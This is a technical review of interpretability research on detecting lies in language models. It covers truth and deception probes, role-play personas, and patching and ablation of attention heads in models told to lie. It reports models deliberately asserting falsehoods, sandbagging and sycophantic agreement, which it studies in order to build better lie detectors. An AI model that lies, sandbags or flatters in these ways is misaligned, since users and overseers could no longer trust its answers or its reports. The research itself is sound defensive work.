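In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy from a language model's activations. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) showed that their classifier failed on the same kind of statement when it contained the word "not". The classifier had learned a pattern that correlated with truth in its training data but not in general.

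Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets of statements so simple that the model almost certainly understood them. Most followed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" and "[Number] is larger than [number]". The datasets also included negated versions, statements joined by "and" or "or", and more varied statements from earlier work.

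A probe might also separate text by how probable it is, since true statements tend to be more probable. Negated statements help to rule this out because the false ones are often more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though that completion is false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, so the truth probes must have used more than probability.

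To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced individual activations with those from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the end of the statement and at its full stop could change whether the model called the statement true or false. Marks and Tegmark interpreted these activations as a summary of the statement, including whether it is true, and trained their probes on them.

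In the two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, although the datasets have almost nothing in common except that both contain true and false statements.

Smaller models and earlier layers had less general directions. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false in opposite directions, whereas in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Plain and negated city statements also separated in opposite directions in the 13B model's early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction in later layers. One explanation Marks and Tegmark offer is that some of these directions represent close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and they appear together in both the true statement "Beijing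 is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activations for false statements produced the same probe output as the average activations for true ones.

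Their measure of success compares the shift in the model's answers with the normal gap between true and false statements. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.6, the effect is 1.2 / 1.4, or 0.86. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. These are some of the results:

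| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated city statements | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Plain and negated city statements | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
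| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The truth probes produced by different methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13B model, the direction found by difference of means changed the answers much more than the others did, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction. This advantage was smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression sometimes did better.

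The third row of the table casts some doubt on the claim that the edits act on truth, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, also changed many answers. Truth and probability have a 0.95 correlation for the Spanish translations, which may partly explain this, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. They also point out that uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

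### Why negation broke the probes

Training on negated statements improved transfer to other negated statements, but this left open whether models have one general truth direction or a separate one for each type of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions account for most of the pattern. They approximate the activation a for a statement as

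a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. Among negated statements it points the opposite way, towards the false ones.

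To see how this breaks a probe, set t_G to (1, 0), t_P to (0, 1) and μ to zero:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital | No | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Sydney is not the capital | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra is not the capital | No | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements learns the direction (1, 1), which separates them perfectly but gives both negated statements a score of 0. With all four statements, the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along t_G and classifies every statement correctly.

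Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from statements on six topics, using the activation at the full stop in layer 12. On topics left out of training, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P classified affirmative statements accurately but misclassified nearly all negated ones. Two principal components explained more than 60% of the truth-related variance, and adding sentences with "and" and "or" did not produce a significant third component. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

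Some information related to truth lies outside the two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic, which is why they balanced the topics in their training data.

The lie detector combines a score along t_G with a score for whether the sentence is negated, and adjusts for length. On unseen topics, it was no better than logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements (93.9% against 94.5%). On sentences with "and" or "or", it reached 75.1%, against 70.2% for logistic regression.

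The advantage was larger on lies that the model generated itself. In one of 26 role-playing scenarios, an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about insects. In a matching version, the house has no termites. One of the researchers sorted Llama's replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies. The detector classified 95% of these correctly, against 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues give 82% for real-world lies in the paper's conference abstract and 94% in the abstract of a later version.

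No truth probe can work for every sentence. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". This sentence is false if the probe scores it as true and true if the probe scores it as false, so the probe is wrong either way. A small probe that Jansma trained on Qwen3.5-4B classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to sentences like this one. Few practical uses of a lie detector involve such sentences.

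### Truth, deception and the coming answer

A probe trained on true and false statements may track whether a statement is true. It may also track whether the model is being deceptive, or what the model is about to say. All three can give the same labels on one dataset and different labels on another. Suppose a researcher shows a model a statement about Australia's capital, asks whether it is true, and tells the model either to be honest or to lie:

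| Statement | Instruction | Statement true? | Model lying? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Be honest | Yes | No | "True" |
| Sydney is the capital | Be honest | No | No | "False" |
| Canberra is the capital | Lie | Yes | Yes | "False" |
| Sydney is the capital | Lie | No | Yes | "True" |

If every prompt is honest, the model's answer always matches the truth of the statement, so a probe could learn either one. Using only the Canberra statement creates a similar problem, because the model always answers "False" when it lies. All four cases are needed to separate truth, answer and lying. When Campbell and colleagues applied truth probes trained on honest runs of Llama-2 to lying runs, the probes' predictions reversed in later layers, as expected if the probes in those layers had learned the answer.

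Marks and Tegmark limit their claims to the truth of statements. They exclude deception and cases where the model is only following instructions, such as a false answer after "Answer this question incorrectly". The probe's position also matters. The activation at the full stop of a statement in the prompt comes before the model has to reply, whereas the model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last template token.

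A truth probe can help detect a lie only when its output is compared with the model's answer. If the probe indicates that "Canberra is the capital" is true and the model replies "False", the mismatch suggests a lie. A deception probe is meant to detect the lie directly, but it has to work for whatever form the lie takes.

### How many directions for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025, *Caught in the Act*) asked Qwen models to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probe's accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for larger ones, and above 90% for a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

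They also counted directions by iterative null-space projection. After training a probe with direction w, scaled to length 1, they removed that direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

The researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3B model and nearly 100 for the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model.

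These numbers are not counts of separate kinds of deception, because every round used the same task, and they may not be counts of separate features either. In the earlier example with truth and formality, logistic regression found the direction (1, −1). After that direction is removed, true statements still score higher on average along (1, 1), so a second probe would succeed although there is only one truth feature. If the first round had removed the difference of means instead, true and false statements would have had the same average, and a linear probe would have had almost nothing to learn.

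The probes may also have detected bad arguments rather than deception. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for wrong arguments may not capture true deception and that their explicit prompts strongly influenced the results.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of deception more directly in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each pair of training examples has the same reply from the model, such as a sentence about the blue whale, but a different system prompt. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They discard the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe has to detect the effect of the prompt and cannot learn whether the finished sentence is true.

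They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B the prompt explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, not the content of the statement. But the performance of a probe that responded to the wording of the system prompt would also depend heavily on the choice of prompt, so this result alone doesn't show that the probes capture intention.

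Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs of prompts for specific kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and dishonesty under pressure. These are the average AUROCs on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best kind-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

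The generic probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, which left little room for improvement. On MASK questions about known facts it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions. Prompts about concealment worked well for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The best probe there raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657.

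The 0.797 figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. With more than 20 candidates, some would do well by chance. Tests on synthetic data suggested that someone who knows the kind of deception in advance could reach a similar score.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each of those nine had a direction that separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly, but the generic direction often failed to capture it. Some of the near-perfect probes may have relied on quirks of their dataset, which would exaggerate the differences between kinds of deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also notes that some of the kinds Natarajan and colleagues studied overlap heavily. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work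 and that of Boxo and colleagues as reasons to train more flexible probes on more varied lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares single directions, the two-dimensional method of Bürger and colleagues, null-space projection and nonlinear probes to test whether detecting deception requires more than one direction.

### A scholar of 1500

Role play can lead a model to say false things without any instruction to lie. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The test statements were false claims that people believed at the time. An example would be the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

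The models called 3% to 6% of these falsehoods true without the persona and 41% to 89% true with it. Truth probe readings shifted in the same direction, as though the models now represented the falsehoods as true. Taken at face value, these readings would suggest that the models were sincere within their role and not lying.

Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the models' activations. If the persona worked by changing what the models represented as true, removing them should have mostly restored the normal answers, but it reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For a model whose rate rose from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it to about 57%.

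A second probe, at the position where the model generates its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning produced the persona.

A direction can predict an answer this well without causing it if the persona affects both. Suppose the persona adds (3, 3) to an activation, and the truth probe reads only the first number. Later layers calculate support for the answer "true" as 0.1 times the first number plus 0.9 times the second, which gives 3. Setting the first number to zero lowers the support by 10%, to 2.7. The probe's reading rises whenever the persona is present, but most of the persona's effect on the answer comes through the second number.

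This is consistent with the interventions by Marks and Tegmark, who added a truth direction while a model was labelling translations and showed that it could change the labels. Ghosh removed truth directions while a model was playing a role and showed that most of the effect did not depend on them. A model may use a direction in one task and largely bypass it in another, so a causal test on simple statements does not establish how the model produces false answers in other tasks.

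Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect across at least four model families but less certain of the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes. A nonlinear representation of truth could still encode the persona's answer, and so could a linear one that the probes missed. Ghosh infers that some other feature, which the persona activates at the answer position, is responsible.

*When role playing do models believe what they say* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with ones they did not believe, on the same topics. Both sets are false today, so a difference between them reflects the persona rather than the truth. The study also induces its personas in four ways, from light to heavy, because a truth probe might follow a role induced by one method but not another.

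A probe that follows the role a model is playing is a problem for lie detection, because it would show no mismatch when the model asserts something false in character, even if the model would reject the same statement out of character. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that prompting alone cannot solve this, because everything in a prompt, including a request to stop playing the role, is more context for the model to respond to.

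### Directions that a model does not use

The gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses also appears outside role play. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of components. Some features differed reliably between correct and incorrect answers but had no link to the model's confidence. Suppressing most of these barely changed accuracy, while suppressing the features linked only to uncertainty severely reduced it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always succeed together.

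If adding a direction changes a model's output, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, but it does not establish what the direction represents. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. If the vector stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered well for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated task.

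## Patching and ablating components in models told to lie

Unlike probes, patching and ablation can test which parts of a model affect its answer. Researchers have used both to look for the layers and attention heads that make a model answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

### Two runs and a replacement

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", with an instruction either to be honest about whether it is true or to lie. The experiment has four steps:

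1. Run the model with the honest instruction and store its activations. It answers "True".
2. Run it with the instruction to lie. It answers "False".
3. Repeat the lying run, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored output from the honest run. The later layers compute the rest from this altered state.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the honest one.

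The usual measure starts from the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Normalising it gives the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD lying) / (LD honest − LD lying)

Suppose LD is +4 in the honest run, −3 in the lying run and +1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 4/7, or 57%. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves LD at its lying-run value and 1 if it fully restores the honest-run value.

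Some studies count changed answers instead. In this example, the answer changes from "False" to "True" when LD rises above zero, which takes a recovery of 3/7, or 43%. A head that recovers 15% on its own would therefore count as having no effect, although three such heads could together change the answer if their effects added up.

Copying activations from an honest run into a lying run tests whether they are enough to restore the right answer, and copying activations from a lying run into an honest run tests whether they are enough to produce the lie. Neither test shows that the model needs the component to lie, because another component might do the same job.

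### What to put in place of a component

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researcher must replace the component's output with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. For example, a head's output might be a single number that averages 4 under honest prompts, 6 under lying prompts and 5 over both. In a lying run, patching replaces the 6 with a 4, mean ablation replaces it with a 5, and zero ablation replaces it with a 0.

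The later layers have never received a 0 from this head, so their response to a 0 may have nothing to do with lying. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference prompts. In this example, mean ablation deletes the difference of 1 between lying prompts and the average, while zeroing also deletes the constant 5, which later layers may rely on for something as general as grammar. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

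The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over lying prompts alone would restore the 6. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and compares mean ablation with several alternatives. These include resample ablation, which uses the component's output on another randomly chosen input, and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation as a check.

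### Forty-six heads in Llama-2

Later work on instructed lying builds on a study by Campbell and colleagues, who asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether statements on six topics were true. They kept only statements that the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat judged correctly with a probability above 85%, so that wrong answers from the larger model were unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

When told to lie, the model was more likely to start its reply with "False" than with "True", because it tended to put filler words before "True". The researchers therefore wrote the opening of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token had to be the answer.

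Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each of the model's 5,120 attention heads. Some probes in the early and middle layers were about 90% accurate when transferred between honest and lying prompts. Around layer 23, the predictions of some transferred probes began to reverse, and their accuracy fell to 10%. The researchers suggested that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate around layers 19 to 23.

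An experiment in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the other explanation, that probes in the later layers follow the model's answer. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts may have learned either one. Qwen2.5-14B deceived rivals 94% of the time. On rival prompts, a probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.019 at the last layer, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

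So the true bit was still there, and the first probe had probably followed the required answer. If Llama-2 works the same way, its later layers may hold both the truth of the statement and the answer the model is about to give, with no negated truth value. The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may be reading a copy of the bit, which the prompt states. Jayabahu does not claim to have explained earlier reversals, and Campbell and colleagues left open whether the flip concerns truth, intent or the answer token.

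Patching gave more direct evidence. Researchers copied the outputs of all heads in five consecutive layers from the honest run to the lying run, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying run's accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%. The patched heads must work through later components, because attention layers before layer 40 had little or no direct effect on the logits of "True" and "False". Most of the direct effect came from layers 45 to 75.

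To narrow the search, the researchers patched the 320 heads in the five layers, leaving out a different head each time. Leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, gave an accuracy of 83%, better than patching all 320. They suggest this may be because some of the other heads make the honest answer less likely.

The search used only 50 statements, so each answer counted for two percentage points and a head could qualify by changing a single one. The 46 heads nevertheless had an effect on topics that played no part in the search:

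| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, 46 heads patched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |

The last column applies the recovery formula to the accuracies in the other three. The patched model did poorly on chemical elements partly because the honest model did too. On inventions, the problem was the patch, which closed only a third of the gap. But with a different lying prompt and a different opening to the reply, patching the same heads reached 89.0% on inventions and 91.4% on elements, so the topic alone does not explain the weaker transfer.

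The result also depended on the wording of the instruction. On scientific facts, the patched model reached 88.7% when the prompt asked for answers "in a deceptive manner" but 44.0% when it asked for them "in an inaccurate manner". This could mean that the heads are tied more to deception than to error, but one pair of phrases is too little evidence to tell.

Copying in the opposite direction, from lying runs to honest ones, lowered accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5% with the prompt used in the search. With the prompt about a deceptive manner, it lowered accuracy only to 71.1%, and it barely changed accuracy on companies.

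### Does the patch carry honesty or the answer?

The activations came from an honest run on the same statement as the lying run, so the patched heads may have carried either an instruction to be honest or just the answer "True". Patching in the answer would also make a lying model answer correctly, but it would reveal little about how the model lies.

Some evidence counts against a finished answer being present at the last position. Patching the 46 heads at that position alone raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to only 8.8%. Accuracy rose to 35.2% when the heads were patched at the last 10 positions, 70.4% at the last 15, and 83.0% at the last 25. But the answer could also have been present at several earlier positions after the end of the statement.

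To test whether the attention heads carry an instruction to be honest or the answer itself, a researcher could copy their activations from an honest run on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" into a lying run on "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The model should then answer "True", which is correct for Canberra, if the heads carry the instruction, or "False", which was correct for Sydney, if they carry the answer.

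Campbell and colleagues did not report this test, but a later study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct largely avoids the problem. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) averaged each head's activations over lying runs and copied the averages into honest runs. An average over many statements contains little information about whether any one of them is true, so the patch was unlikely to transfer a specific answer. It still changed the model's behaviour, and the heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15.

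### Switching off parts of Llama-3.1

Huan and colleagues had used zero ablation on the same model a year earlier. They focused on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the logit lens had shown false candidate answers. They tested the model on 200 questions, using the ten-point liar score.

Zeroing the MLPs at the template tokens, five layers at a time, sharply reduced the liar score in layers 1 to 15, and the model often went back to telling the truth. Blocking particular attention connections prevents one position from reading another but leaves the rest of the layer working. It impaired the model's lying when the template tokens could not read the subject of the question, such as "Australia", around layer 10, or words such as "lie" and "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. Zeroing the whole attention output at the last token, one layer at a time, had the largest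 effect near layer 13.

From this they inferred that information about the subject and the instruction reaches the template tokens around layers 10 to 12, where the MLPs help combine it, and that the result reaches the last token near layer 13. They describe the template tokens as a scratchpad for the lie.

The attention results fit this account better than the MLP results do. The liar score fell most when the researchers removed MLPs around layer 2. If the template tokens do not receive information from the instruction until layer 11, an MLP at layer 2 can hardly be helping to compute the lie. Zeroing it more likely damages the template tokens' representations in a general way, so that later layers can no longer use them. The evidence for the last step is also incomplete, because zeroing all attention at the last token also stops it from receiving information directly from the question and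 the instruction.

To check whether they had merely broken the model, Huan and colleagues removed the same components while it was answering honestly. Removing MLPs or attention at the template tokens had little effect on its answers. The liar score changed around layer 2, but when they read the replies, they found that the model was still telling the truth in different wording, which the automatic scoring had missed. The model can therefore retrieve and state a fact without these components. However, removing an early MLP affects more than lying, since it changed the wording of honest answers.

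### Twelve heads out of 1,024

Huan and colleagues next zeroed individual heads in layers 13 and 15 and found that only a few mattered. Head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15 had unusually large effects. This suggested that removing a small set of heads might be enough to stop the lying.

The researchers could not test every set of 12 heads, because there are about 3 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 from 1,024. They used a greedy search instead. It finds the head whose removal reduces lying most, keeps that head switched off, then finds the best second head to remove, and so on until it has chosen 12. This takes about 12,000 comparisons.

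The test used questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly and almost always falsely when told to lie. P(lying) started above 0.9, and P(hallucination) was below 0.1. With 12 heads zeroed, P(lying) fell to the level of P(hallucination), so the model gave the right answer about as often as it did without any instruction to lie. This is stronger evidence than a fall in the liar score, because a model that had stopped working would have kept a high P(lying).

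The effect also appeared in a longer reply. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 attention heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon. This example comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in later layers (13 to 23 of 28). Here they blocked only the last token's attention to the template tokens, which tests the scratchpad account better than their method on Llama did. As in Llama, a few heads had most of the effect when zeroed one at a time, though the layer and head numbers differed.

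### Damaged models and lucky selections

Huan and colleagues conclude that lying depends on a "lying circuit", meaning components of the network dedicated to lying. Before accepting this conclusion, we would want to know whether removing other heads has the same effect, whether the result depends on setting the heads' outputs to zero, and whether it holds for questions that weren't used to find the heads.

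A greedy search can choose useless heads by chance. If no head had any real effect, but the choice of questions made each measurement vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 1,024 heads would still seem to reduce lying by about 6 points. Chance on this scale cannot explain a fall in lying from over 90% to under 10%, but it could add several irrelevant heads to the set of twelve. The heads might also have real effects that occur only with the prompts used in the search. Researchers can address both problems by choosing heads on one set of questions and prompts and measuring the effect on another. Huan and colleagues don't mention a held-out set when they describe their search, whereas Campbell and colleagues tested their heads on new topics and prompts.

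Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects and patched up to 30 of the highest-ranked ones together. They also patched the same number of random heads, a control that both earlier studies lacked. A handful of the highest-ranked heads produced most of the total effect, while random heads produced almost none. Because the patches used activations from real lying runs, zeroing cannot explain why a few heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B matter so much. The study covered 20 different lying prompts, with up to 100 examples for each.

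Their percentages are not comparable with the recovery score above, which divides by the whole gap between the honest and lying runs. They divide the change in the logit difference by the logit difference before patching. If a patch lowers the difference in an honest run from +4 to +1, their measure gives 3/4, or 75%. If the gap between the runs is 7, dividing by it gives 3/7, or 43%.

Random heads are still an imperfect comparison if the selected heads write unusually large vectors to the residual stream, because removing a large vector may disturb the model whatever the head's function. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) therefore compared the selected heads with random heads whose output weights were similar in size. Pandey studied heads that are active both when a model judges false statements and when it agrees with a mistaken user. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing these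 heads shifted the logit difference by 3.91, against 0.61 for the matched random heads. In Mistral-7B the figures were 0.45 and 0.31, so much of the effect there may come from the size of the heads' output weights alone.

Pandey also checked whether zeroing these heads destroyed factual knowledge. Accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70% in Gemma-2-2B and from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-8B it stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, so that result doesn't show whether knowledge survived. Huan and colleagues report no such figure for their twelve heads. They measured performance on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, only for steering vectors.

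Ablation is harder to interpret in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, copying the activations of Pandey's heads from one run into another closed 13.1% of the gap between the runs, compared with 0.7% for random heads, but mean ablation of the same heads had no detectable effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other components can take over when a few heads are missing. An ablation with no effect is therefore only weak evidence that a component isn't involved.

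### Lying and following instructions

Even if all these controls succeed, the most serious doubt about a lying circuit is that removing the heads may only stop the instruction to lie from reaching the end of the prompt. Without that instruction, the model tells the truth by default.

The controls that would settle this use instructions that have nothing to do with deception. The table gives the expected answers after removal of the heads, under three accounts of what the heads do:

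| Request | Heads used only for lying | Heads used for any switch to another answer | Heads used for instructions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Name an Australian city other than the capital | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Name the capital of Australia in upper case | CANBERRA | CANBERRA | Canberra |

Huan and colleagues tested only the request to lie, and all three accounts predict the same result for it. Their honest control does not distinguish the accounts either. A model that is just answering a question has no unusual instruction to carry out, so heads that serve instructions in general would seem unimportant there too.

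One prompt that Campbell and colleagues tried could have provided the missing comparison. Without mentioning lying, it asks the model to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true, as a test of how well it follows instructions. Llama-2 mostly ignored the instruction and still answered 81.1% of the scientific facts correctly, so there was almost nothing for the patch to reverse. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a newer model that can follow such an instruction.

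The best available evidence that the mechanism is not specific to lying comes from a seating puzzle. Yang and colleagues described Alice and Bob facing each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left, and asked which side the plant is on from Alice's point of view and then from Bob's. To answer the second question, the model has to reverse "left" to "right", but its answer is honest.

For the lying task, they calculated the direction from false to true statements, once under an honest prompt and once under a lying one. For the seating task, they calculated the direction from left to right, once for Alice and once for Bob. They compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In both tasks, the directions were similar in the early layers and nearly opposite in the late ones. The largest fall in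 similarity between an early and a late layer averaged 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for seating, out of a possible 2.

So the reversal that Campbell and colleagues saw in Llama-2 also occurs when a model works out an honest answer from another person's viewpoint. But the measure is rough. It takes the largest fall over all pairs of layers, so even unrelated directions will score above zero, and the researchers therefore compared it with scores from randomly shuffled labels. Hallucinated answers, which they had included as a case where no reversal should occur, scored 0.88, significantly more than the shuffled labels. Sycophantic answers scored 1.16, but this was not significantly more than their shuffled labels gave.

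When Yang and colleagues patched more of the heads in layers 13 to 15, both the lying and the reversal of the truth direction increased. They take this as a sign of a common cause, not as proof that the reversal produces the lie. They patched heads only in the lying task, so it is unknown whether these heads also produce the reversal in the seating task.

Ordinary instructions follow a similar route through the network. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) gave three Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tasks such as looking up one of two entries in a short list. A prompt might contain "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and then ask for the glyph. They replaced the residual stream at the word "glyph" with the one from a run that asked for "fruit". Up to a certain layer, this usually changed the answer to "orange". Beyond that layer,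 it had almost no effect, because the model had already passed the relevant information to later tokens. Replacing the residual stream at the last token began to change the answer only after that layer. As a control, they replaced tokens that were the same in both prompts, which never changed the answer.

Huan and colleagues found a similar sequence, in which information from the word "lie" moves to later positions in the middle layers and then affects the last token. Pola and Balasubramanian replaced whole residual streams, not individual heads, so their results cannot show that the same heads carry both kinds of instruction. The results do show that this kind of movement does not by itself indicate lying.

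However, Yang and colleagues found the same reversal when a prompt only gave the model a reason to lie, such as a salesperson's targets, so the reversal does not depend on an explicit instruction to lie. A model may still treat a role as an instruction, and they did not patch any heads in this setting. *The Point of No Return* (2026) patches heads in cases where the model deceives without being asked to, using random heads from the same layers and activations from unrelated examples as controls.

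Pandey found that the heads used to judge false statements overlap less with those used in sentiment and topic tasks than the heads used in different correctness tasks overlap with each other. That suggests some specialisation, but recognising sentiment differs from obeying an instruction to change an answer. For instructed lying, Pandey used path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection between components. Connections from the selected heads had between 3.6 and 540 times the effect of connections from other heads, depending on the model. The comparison was again between a prompt to lie and a prompt to be honest, so it cannot separate lying from following instructions.

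In Llama-3.1-8B, a small number of attention heads in the middle layers largely determine whether an instruction to lie changes the answer. The experiments do not establish that these heads form a circuit for lying. None of these studies removed the heads and then measured how well the model followed harmless instructions, which would be the most direct test of their function.

### Errors in fast approximations

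Patching every head is expensive. Llama-2-70b has 5,120 heads, so testing each one on 100 prompts takes 512,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, at a cost of roughly two runs and one backward pass per prompt. A backward pass is the calculation used in training, and it gives the gradient, or how fast the output changes as each activation changes. If M is the output measure, a an activation and δ the change that patching would make to it, then

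estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

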